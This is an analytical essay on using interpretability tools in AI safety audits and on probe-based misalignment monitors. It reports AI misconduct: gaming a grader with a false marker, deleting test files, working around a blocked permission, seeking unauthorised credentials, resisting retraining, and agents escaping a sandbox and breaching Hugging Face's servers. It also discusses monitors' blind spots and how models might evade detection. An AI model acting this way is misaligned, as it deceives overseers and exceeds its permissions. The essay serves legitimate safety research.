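In one of the Mythos Preview transcripts, the model was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace when a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the NLA's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". As in the invented nerve-agent case, the descriptions cannot show whether the model refused because of the danger or because it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a similar case from Mythos 5, in which the model stopped while writing a cyberattack manual. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a test, but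 Anthropic writes that it cannot determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

### Suppressing the representation

Anthropic steered models away from recognising tests or fiction to find out whether that recognition changes their behaviour. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. They suppressed each direction at every token and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of wrongdoing.

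| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Older model, Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions in the tempting scenarios, which is good evidence that disturbance alone did not cause the increase. The control is weaker for the four prompt-based directions, because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features. The 8–9 per cent is also the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 0 and 5 per cent, and the researchers chose the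 strength to make effects visible.

A larger problem is that the model usually said it was in a test, and suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say so less often. Writing "this is a test" may itself make a model behave better. If so, the experiment shows little about unspoken recognition. Anthropic raises this possibility for a similar pattern in its longer audits. Better evidence comes from a scenario in which the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but deleted them when the researchers suppressed a test-related direction. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual, and Anthropic suggests that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

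The researchers also looked for the effect without steering. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned tests too often for the analysis to work. Among responses that did not mention a test, the strength of the features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

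Another explanation is that the directions mix recognition of tests with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, but it cannot rule it out. It concludes that recognition accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on some tests. The unchanged result on financial crimes is less reassuring than it looks, because the model may have recognised those tests less often to begin with, or may have represented them in a way the 14 directions missed.

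For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic built three new recognition directions from pairs of prompts about tests, monitoring, and behaving differently under observation. The control directions came from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." Suppressing the recognition directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

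Anthropic reports generally limited changes in behaviour for Mythos 5 too. It writes that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

These experiments give a better estimate of the risk than recognition rates, but they don't set an upper limit, because incomplete suppression can hide part of the effect. The effect also may not grow steadily as the intervention gets stronger. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, because the model carried on by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the same feature also reduced it, because the model began to refuse. An auditor who tried only one of these changes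 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the feature.

### Checks behind individual findings

Anthropic checked some findings much more thoroughly than others. The table covers the main cases from Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

| Finding | Checks | Anthropic's reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 answers in Russian because it represents the user as Russian | Prompt edit, training-data search | NLA descriptions can invent details |
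| Mythos Preview recognises audits as tests | Second tool (a probe), real-use comparison, steering with controls | The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the NLA |
| Mythos Preview adds a false "no macros used" marker to fool a grader | No causal test | It is unknown whether representing a grader affected the output |
| Mythos Preview deletes a test file while representing a grader | Second tool (an SAE), which found rule-breaking but no grader; no causal test | The SAE was probably too limited |
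| Mythos 5 represents graders in coding tasks | Second tool (probes), steering with a control, prompt edits, real-use comparison; an SAE attempt failed | The tests used a different version of the model, and other factors matter too |
| Mythos 5 stops a search early because it thinks its token budget is low | Token counter, which showed plenty left; no causal test | The NLA evidence only "suggests" this cause |

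The best-supported of these findings concerns the graders in Mythos 5's training, which are programs or other models that score its work. The NLA's descriptions often referred to a grader in coding tasks where a model could win points by pleasing one. Anthropic then suppressed directions associated with being graded. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it was following instructions. Its training score also fell, and it fell most when Anthropic suppressed the direction that most closely matched the hypothesis.

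The researchers then edited the training prompts to look more like real use, and the results showed that the explanation was incomplete. The same habits became less common, but the NLA's references to graders fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have encouraged the habits. The edits were a useful check because they were able to contradict the explanation, as they partly did here.

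The evidence for the claim about the token budget is much weaker. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively, and the model stopped after one tool call. The NLA's descriptions mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although 2.43 million tokens remained. Anthropic writes that this suggests the false impression partly caused the early stop. Elsewhere in the same card, it warns that NLA descriptions alone show only that a model associates its situation with a concept, not that it acts on it. A causal claim needs further evidence, such as repeating the task with a prompt that rules out a token shortage.

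Anthropic's method of finding such cases is a further reason for caution, because the Claude model that applies the NLA has instructions to look for contradictions between the descriptions and the stated reasoning. Since NLAs often invent details, a search through enough transcripts will find some contradictions even if every stated reason is honest. Anthropic does discount one of its most alarming examples, in which the descriptions included "weighing sabotage" while the model calmly declined to consent to retraining. The conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the NLA might have produced such phrases anyway.

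### When a second tool adds evidence

Two tools give independent evidence about a hypothesis if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the first tool's output tells us nothing more about what the second will return. They may both be right most of the time, but they must not make the same mistakes. If $A$ and $B$ stand for a "yes" from each tool, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after both} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(A \mid \text{true})}{P(A \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(B \mid \text{true}, A)}{P(B \mid \text{false}, A)}$$

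The last fraction shows how much the second tool adds. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 refusals really involved test recognition. The first tool returns "yes" for 60 per cent of those 100 and 20 per cent of the other 900, and the second tool has the same error rates.

| Outputs | True cases | False cases | Probability of recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| First tool returns yes | 60 | 180 | 25% |
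| Independent second tool also returns yes | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Second tool copies the first half the time, and both return yes | 48 | 108 | 31% |
| Second tool always copies the first | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Independent second tool returns no | 24 | 144 | 14% |

A second tool that always copies the first adds no evidence, so an auditor who treats it as independent is counting the same output twice. A second tool that copies half of its outputs from the first raises the probability by only 6 points, compared with 25 if it were independent.

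The tools in these audits depend on some of the same models and data. The NLA and the probes read activations from the same model, and in the grader study they read the same 50 tokens per transcript. If those activations represent "this prompt looks artificial" instead of "this is a test", both tools can make the same mistake. The verbalizer is a trained version of the model under study, and Claude models judge its descriptions. In the grader study, the Claude model that made the final judgement also received a summary of the training environment, so it could have inferred from the summary that a grader was likely. This weakens the finding that references to graders were concentrated in certain environments.

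Repeated claims within one transcript are not independent evidence. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, the NLA mentioned a grader at about 10 per cent of tokens, which Anthropic gives as a reason to trust the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims are more often true than isolated ones, but neighbouring activations carry much of the same information, so a tool can make the same error many times. The prompt also stated that most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the NLA's references to a grader could have come from the prompt.

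For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures of test recognition: probes, the NLA and the model's own answers when asked how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. The measures were positively but weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of recognition or may be noisy or flawed. Weakly correlated measures can still provide useful evidence. In the invented example, two independent tools would have a correlation of only about 0.17 even if half of all cases were true, because each is wrong so often. Neither tool would be reliable alone, but agreement between them would still be evidence.

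Failed checks should count as well. Anthropic found no SAE feature for recognising graders in either Mythos model, and both times attributed this to limitations in the SAEs or in its methods for interpreting them. That may be correct, since an SAE cannot detect a concept it has no feature for. In that case the missing feature is not evidence against the finding, but the SAE could not have tested the finding either. Auditors can avoid explaining away unwelcome results by deciding beforehand what a tool should show if the hypothesis is true.

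Auditors should also decide what would count as disagreement between tools. When Mythos Preview tried to get round a blocked permission setting, SAE features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the NLA's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the features as a sign that the model represented getting round a check, but didn't represent it as wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but if auditors can reconcile almost any pair of outputs, agreement between tools is weak evidence.

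Evidence from outside the activations is more independent. Auditors can check for faulty training examples, or for a change in behaviour after a prompt edit, without relying on an NLA's accuracy. Prompt edits can even settle safety-relevant questions without an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues traced one model's willingness to help an employee covertly bypass a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

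The blogger thezvi, in his post *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, makes another argument that doesn't depend on activations. He accepts that test recognition could explain much of the model's better safety record, but says the model also improved in situations that could have come up in real use and gave it too little context to know it was being tested. If he is right, those improvements support Anthropic's view that recognition is not the whole explanation, and errors in the SAE could not have produced them.

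### Whether uncertain findings improve an audit

Anthropic recommends studying a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. The best argument for this comes from Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary tests had found no misaligned actions, but suppression showed that this was partly because the model treated the tests as artificial. Whatever the exact size of the effect, the suppression result gave Anthropic a reason to make its tests more realistic. An uncertain finding is also fairly safe to act on if it makes auditors more cautious. If an NLA wrongly indicates that the model recognized a test, auditors may discount a genuine good result and spend time on another test.

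Anthropic does not rest its confidence in Mythos 5 on these tools alone. It gives three other reasons for thinking that it can still detect major problems:

- Some of the worst scenarios would happen inside the company, where it has realistic data for building tests.
- Earlier models have mostly behaved in real use as testing predicted.
- The most extreme situations might look like tests to a model even if they were real, so suspicion during testing may be partly realistic. Anthropic calls this reason more speculative.

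The suppression results add to this case, and it would not collapse if they turned out to be wrong.

The opposing concern is that a finding can influence people more than its evidence justifies. While Mythos 5 was working on a long programming task, an NLA produced the description "I'm tired, risk of errors increases", which reads like a confession. A warning elsewhere in a document of more than 300 pages may do little to weaken that impression. Some tool outputs did mislead the predictor in the test by Karvonen and colleagues. The danger is greatest when a finding is reassuring. An auditor who sees no sign of test recognition may trust an unreliable good score, and outsiders can't easily check the finding because Anthropic released trained NLAs for open models but not for Claude.

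It is also unclear how often the tools change a decision. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from its tests on blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's own words were enough for that decision. The model had said very often that it was in a test, and the tests were all variants of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that in all of them it often recognized the test without saying so.

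On the present evidence, both views are right about different findings. The suppression experiments and the grader study included controls and could have failed, so they deserve some weight in a decision about release. The claims about fatigue and token budgets rest on untested descriptions and should count only as suggestions for further experiments.

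## Ruling out a danger, and watching for one in use

Most findings from Anthropic's audits were signs that something was present in a model, such as a suspicion of being tested. A company about to release a model also wants to know that something is absent, above all that the model is not deceiving its testers. After release, it needs a monitor that raises an alarm if the danger appears anyway. Both uses depend on how often a tool fails to detect what it is meant to find, which matters much less when the tool is only used to suggest ideas.

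### Why finding no deception proves little

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to give highly reliable assurance that an AI system isn't deceptive. He was answering an argument he had once accepted, that only interpretability can establish whether a system is honest. According to that argument, a capable deceptive system could write whatever its testers hoped to read, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda agrees that relying on outputs alone has deep flaws, but he objects that the argument ignores equally deep flaws in interpretability.

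His case starts with the errors of current tools. Networks may spread one concept over many neurons, SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and people misread the features they do find. Researchers also have no record of a model's true workings to check their results against, so they rely on indirect measures of varying quality and can't tell how much they have missed.

Another difficulty is the models themselves, which Nanda thinks contain some clean structure along with a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that an important capability such as deception would belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. Most of the best results also come from toy models or outdated language models. He expects researchers to solve this problem of scale, probably with a lot of help from AI systems, but the mistakes of those systems would add to those of the tools.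 A capable model might even learn to organise its computation so that the tools fail to detect its aims.

Finding no deception in a model would show that there is none only if researchers understood enough of the model, and it is unclear how much is enough. Nanda asks whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would do, and considers the certainty needed for a high-stakes release far beyond current abilities. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

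The most important premise seems to be the lack of known answers to test a tool against. People trust smoke alarms without understanding combustion because manufacturers have tested the alarms on real smoke. If a tool had caught 999 of 1,000 known deceptive models, its clean results would be strong evidence even if most of the network remained unexplained. But nobody has a collection of models that became deceptive on their own and were then exposed by other means.

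One reply to Nanda is that evaluators need not search the part of a model they don't understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of the model, they could run only the understood part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This assumes they completely understand the part they run. Later layers might use small differences in an SAE feature's strength that its label doesn't cover, and parts that are harmless on their own could do something harmful together. The reply would work with a much stricter standard of understanding, but no current method comes close to meeting that standard for a whole language model.

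Nanda is talking about systems far more intelligent than people, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't think output testing can reach that level either. He is also unsure about the long run, since large numbers of AI researchers might find methods nobody has thought of yet.

### How much a clean result lowers the risk

A clean result is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let $p$ be the probability of deception before the check and $c$ the share of deceptive models that the tool catches. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

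$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 models are deceptive, so $p$ is 5 per cent. A tool that catches 80 per cent of them misses 10. If it also clears all 950 honest models, then 10 of the 960 models it clears are deceptive, or about 1 per cent.

| Share of deceptive models caught | Deceptive models missed | All clean results | Risk after a clean result |
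| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 40% | 30 | 980 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 10 | 960 | 1.0% |
| 98% | 1 | 951 | 0.1% |

A tool that catches 40 per cent of cases reduces the risk by less than half. Even with a good tool, the remaining risk may be too high if a mistake would be catastrophic. To lower the risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the tool has to catch about 98 per cent of cases.

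Showing that a tool is that good takes many known cases. Evaluators would need a perfect score on about 149 randomly chosen cases to be reasonably confident that it catches at least 98 per cent, because a tool that missed 2 per cent would catch all 149 only about 5 per cent of the time ($0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$). The cases would also have to resemble the deception the evaluators worry about. The catch rate for deception that arises naturally is unknown. The rates for planted behaviours ranged from about one in eight audits to more than half, and they may not carry over to natural deception.

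In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods that each add some confidence. A method is worth adding if it detects something and its mistakes differ from those of the others. In the invented example, two tools that each catch 40 per cent of cases, and whose misses are unrelated, would together miss 18 of the 50 deceptive models. A model that passed both would have a 1.9 per cent risk of being deceptive. A third such tool would reduce the risk to 1.1 per cent, almost as low as with one tool that catches 80 per cent. If all three miss the same 30 models, however, the risk is 3.1 per cent, the same as with only one of them.

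His portfolio includes checks that need no interpretability, such as reading a model's chain of thought, or asking many copies of it the same question and looking for inconsistencies. Interpretability can also improve tests of behaviour, as in Anthropic's suppression experiments. He thinks such a combination could add a good deal of safety for early systems that are dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability.

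### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

Part of Nanda's case is that networks are hard to read. Nick Cammarata, who works at the American interpretability startup Goodfire, challenged that view in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had earlier helped to establish the idea that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but in the essay he argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

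Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples are better evidence than the original pair of images, because the new explanation could have failed on them.

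He reports similar results for language models. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, when he worked there in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, and the estimate depends far more on how he decides what counts as one meaning.

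In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the essay's estimate that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, have one main job. (A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. thezvi warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because the two figures measure different things.

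Cammarata's standard allows a neuron's meaning to branch. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He counts this as one concept with offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda's reply that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. Someone free to search for a unifying idea will often find one, so it would help to test whether people can use Cammarata's descriptions to predict a neuron's activity on new text. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

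Even if he is right, Nanda has another reply, which is that readable neurons don't guarantee a complete picture because neurons act together. In his deliberately silly example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and if 3 per cent of its neurons remain unexplained, that leaves 30,000.

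Cammarata answers this by comparing interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He also argues that "deception" is too coarse a category, since deceptive behaviour probably consists of smaller mechanisms that nobody will know about without looking. If his programme succeeded, auditors could search an inventory of mechanisms for dangerous ones, and finding none would be far more informative than it is now. That is a reason to pursue the work, but he describes the most hopeful version as highly speculative, and auditors can't work out from a count of readable neurons how often a search for deception would miss it.

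### What a monitor needs

Monitoring for a danger is a narrower task than ruling it out, but it has to be done in every session. A monitor needs a fixed target, so that everyone knows what an alarm means. Its developers need to know how often it misses that target, and given how often real cases occur, false alarms must be rare enough for someone to handle. The monitor must also be cheap to run, and it must keep working, or be easy to repair, after the company retrains the model.

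Probes were made for this kind of task. The simplest is a linear probe, which turns an activation $h$ into a single score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The list $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Developers train both on activations with known labels, such as "request for a cyberattack" and "ordinary request", and choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Probes do much better on the five requirements than tools that describe activations in free text:

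| Requirement | Activation oracles and NLAs | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed target | Output may be about anything, so a second model usually has to judge it | One property, chosen before training |
| Known miss rate | Unknown for claims about a model's beliefs or motives | Measurable on labelled cases, for inputs like those |
| Few false alarms | False details are common | Developers can raise the threshold and accept more misses |
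| Low cost | A further language model has to run; an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation | About one multiplication per number in the activation |
| Stability after retraining | Needs rechecking, and perhaps retraining of one or two language models | Needs rechecking, and perhaps retraining of one small classifier |

An activation oracle that can answer only yes or no is more like a probe, because its target is fixed and the probability of "yes" can serve as a score. The Jacobian lens is even more like one, because its score for a single word is, apart from some rescaling, the activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights, as in a linear probe. A developer who chose the word "fake" in advance and set a threshold would have built a probe without any labelled examples, but would still need them to find out how often it was wrong. An SAE feature can serve as a probe in the same way.

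Like the other tools, a probe meant to detect tests may detect harm instead. Its measured miss rate also may not hold for new kinds of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) identifies this second problem as the main remaining obstacle to using probes against misuse of Google's models. Existing probes had particular trouble with inputs much longer than those in their training data.

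The length of a conversation can affect how well a linear probe works as a monitor. The probe scores one token at a time, so developers have to combine the scores for a whole conversation. If they take the average, 20 incriminating tokens make up a tenth of a 200-token conversation but only a ten-thousandth of a 200,000-token transcript, where they hardly change the result. If they take the highest score, longer transcripts have more chances to produce a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, and the errors were unrelated, the monitor would wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of harmless 200-token conversations and 86 per cent of harmless 200,000-token transcripts.

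A moving average is a compromise:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score for token $t$ and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older scores fade. A run of suspicious tokens raises $m_t$ wherever it occurs, while a single stray score has little effect. Anthropic tested a probe of this kind. Kramár and colleagues propose several new designs and report that these can handle the change from short to long inputs.

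The paper *Beyond Linear Probes* extends the linear formula in another way, by adding terms that multiply numbers from the activation together, so that the score can depend on combinations. The monitor calculates the terms in order, starting with those that need the least computation, and can stop early if the case is already clear. Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks involved combinations, though a monitor of this kind can learn only those that its labelled examples contain.

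Nanda told 80,000 Hours he was a convert to probes, which he called "a really simple, really boring technique". He thinks they might give more than 99 per cent confidence in a well-studied setting, with known answers and a familiar model, but he would be shocked if they did so on unfamiliar kinds of input in a new generation of models.

### One bad session in a thousand

The invented monitor for misleading refusals caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of other refusals. When 50 of 1,000 refusals were misleading, about a third of its alarms were correct. Serious misbehaviour in ordinary use is probably much rarer. If one session in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 sessions contain 100 bad ones. At the same rates, the monitor would catch 90 of them but also flag 9,990 safe sessions, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

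The people who read alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity teams, which receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They report that 71 per cent of these teams' members experience burnout.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then catches fewer bad sessions. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 90 per cent catch rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.09 per cent of safe sessions, or one in 1,100. Few classifiers can do that and still catch most bad sessions. Suppose a probe has a high AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for safe and bad sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold strict enough for that false-alarm rate, it would catch only about a fifth of the bad sessions. AUROC averages performance over all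 possible thresholds, most of which would be useless when bad sessions are rare.

Companies therefore pass a probe's alarms to a slower and more accurate reviewer, usually a language model that reads the transcript. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the bad sessions it receives. How much it helps depends on whether the sessions that misled the probe also mislead the reviewer:

| Sessions | Bad | Safe | Share of alarms that are correct |
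| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again, if the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the safe sessions it receives | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Flagged again, if the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of them | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

In the better case, a person has 181 alarms to read instead of the 10,080 the probe alone would have produced, and nearly half of the 181 are correct. The reviewer also reads only a tenth of the sessions. This is the main reason for running the probe first, because monitoring every session with a language model is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by Anthropic that its real-time classifiers can raise the cost of running a model by more than 20 per cent.

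A weakness of this arrangement is that the reviewer never sees the ten bad sessions the probe missed. Developers can reduce that number by setting the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm only gives the reviewer one more session to read. A false-alarm rate too high for a monitor that wakes somebody up at night can therefore be acceptable for a filter.

Anthropic has tested such a pair, with several cheap filters in front of a classifier based on its largest and most expensive model. The filter removes inputs that are almost certainly safe and passes on the rest. Anthropic keeps the details of the large model secret for commercial reasons and therefore gives only illustrative costs, so outsiders can't check how much the arrangement would save.

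### Probes that companies already use

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an early commercial case. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in the material its AI agents handle. Goodfire built probes on SAE features and trained them on artificial examples. On real data, these probes did much better than other probes trained on the same task. They also did about as well as language models that read the text, at far lower cost.

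The result is more favourable to SAEs than the comparison across 113 detection tasks, in which SAE features gave no advantage over raw activations. This may be because the change from artificial to real data hurt the other probes more. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so an independent replication would be useful. Unlike lie detection, the task was also easy to validate, because anyone can read a message and see whether it contains an address.

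OpenAI uses probes on a problem closer to the safety hypotheses that auditors care about. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system it uses to monitor its own models internally. The system has four automated layers, followed by human review. The first layer, called Layer 0, consists of activation probes. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

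According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, even if this causes some false alarms. The reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, the investigating agent can read the other transcripts from the same task and run code to examine the evidence.

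OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The random sample is a sensible way to estimate the probes' miss rate in use. If a million sessions pass the probes, the sample contains 50,000. If the later layers find three bad sessions among them, the probes probably missed about 60 in total. If they find none, OpenAI can be 95 per cent confident that the probes missed no more than about 60 in the million.

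Both estimates count only the bad sessions that the later layers can detect. Deception that also fools the reviewer and the investigating agent would not appear in the figures, so the sample can show that the probes are worse than the rest of the system, but not that the whole system is reliable.

NDTV Profit reports that reinforcement learning runs for the leading models and internal use of OpenAI's programming tool Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag so much of this traffic that filtering it first would save little. Whatever the reason, OpenAI uses the more expensive check where it expects a missed problem to do the most harm.

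For the same reason, the system's published successes are weak evidence about probes. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and ran code on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. When the company later ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour, it found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and no independent check of it has appeared.

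In September, the monitors detected a real escape during a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. This is better evidence than a replay because nobody knew in advance what to look for. But if the run was one that skips the probes, then the later layers, which read text and actions, detected the escape.

Activation oracles and NLAs are far from deployable as monitors. Their error rates on the claims that matter are unknown, running them on every token takes too much compute, and a false detail in one description could set off an alarm. The Jacobian lens needs less compute, but nobody has measured its false alarms at realistic base rates, and Nanda expects many. Probes, however, already work as low-compute filters for dangers that developers can define and label.

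Free-text tools may still be useful later, once a probe and a reviewer have reduced thousands of sessions to a few dozen. An investigator then has time to read and check a long description of each one. Anthropic used its NLA roughly this way for Mythos 5, on transcripts that probes and a Claude model had singled out.
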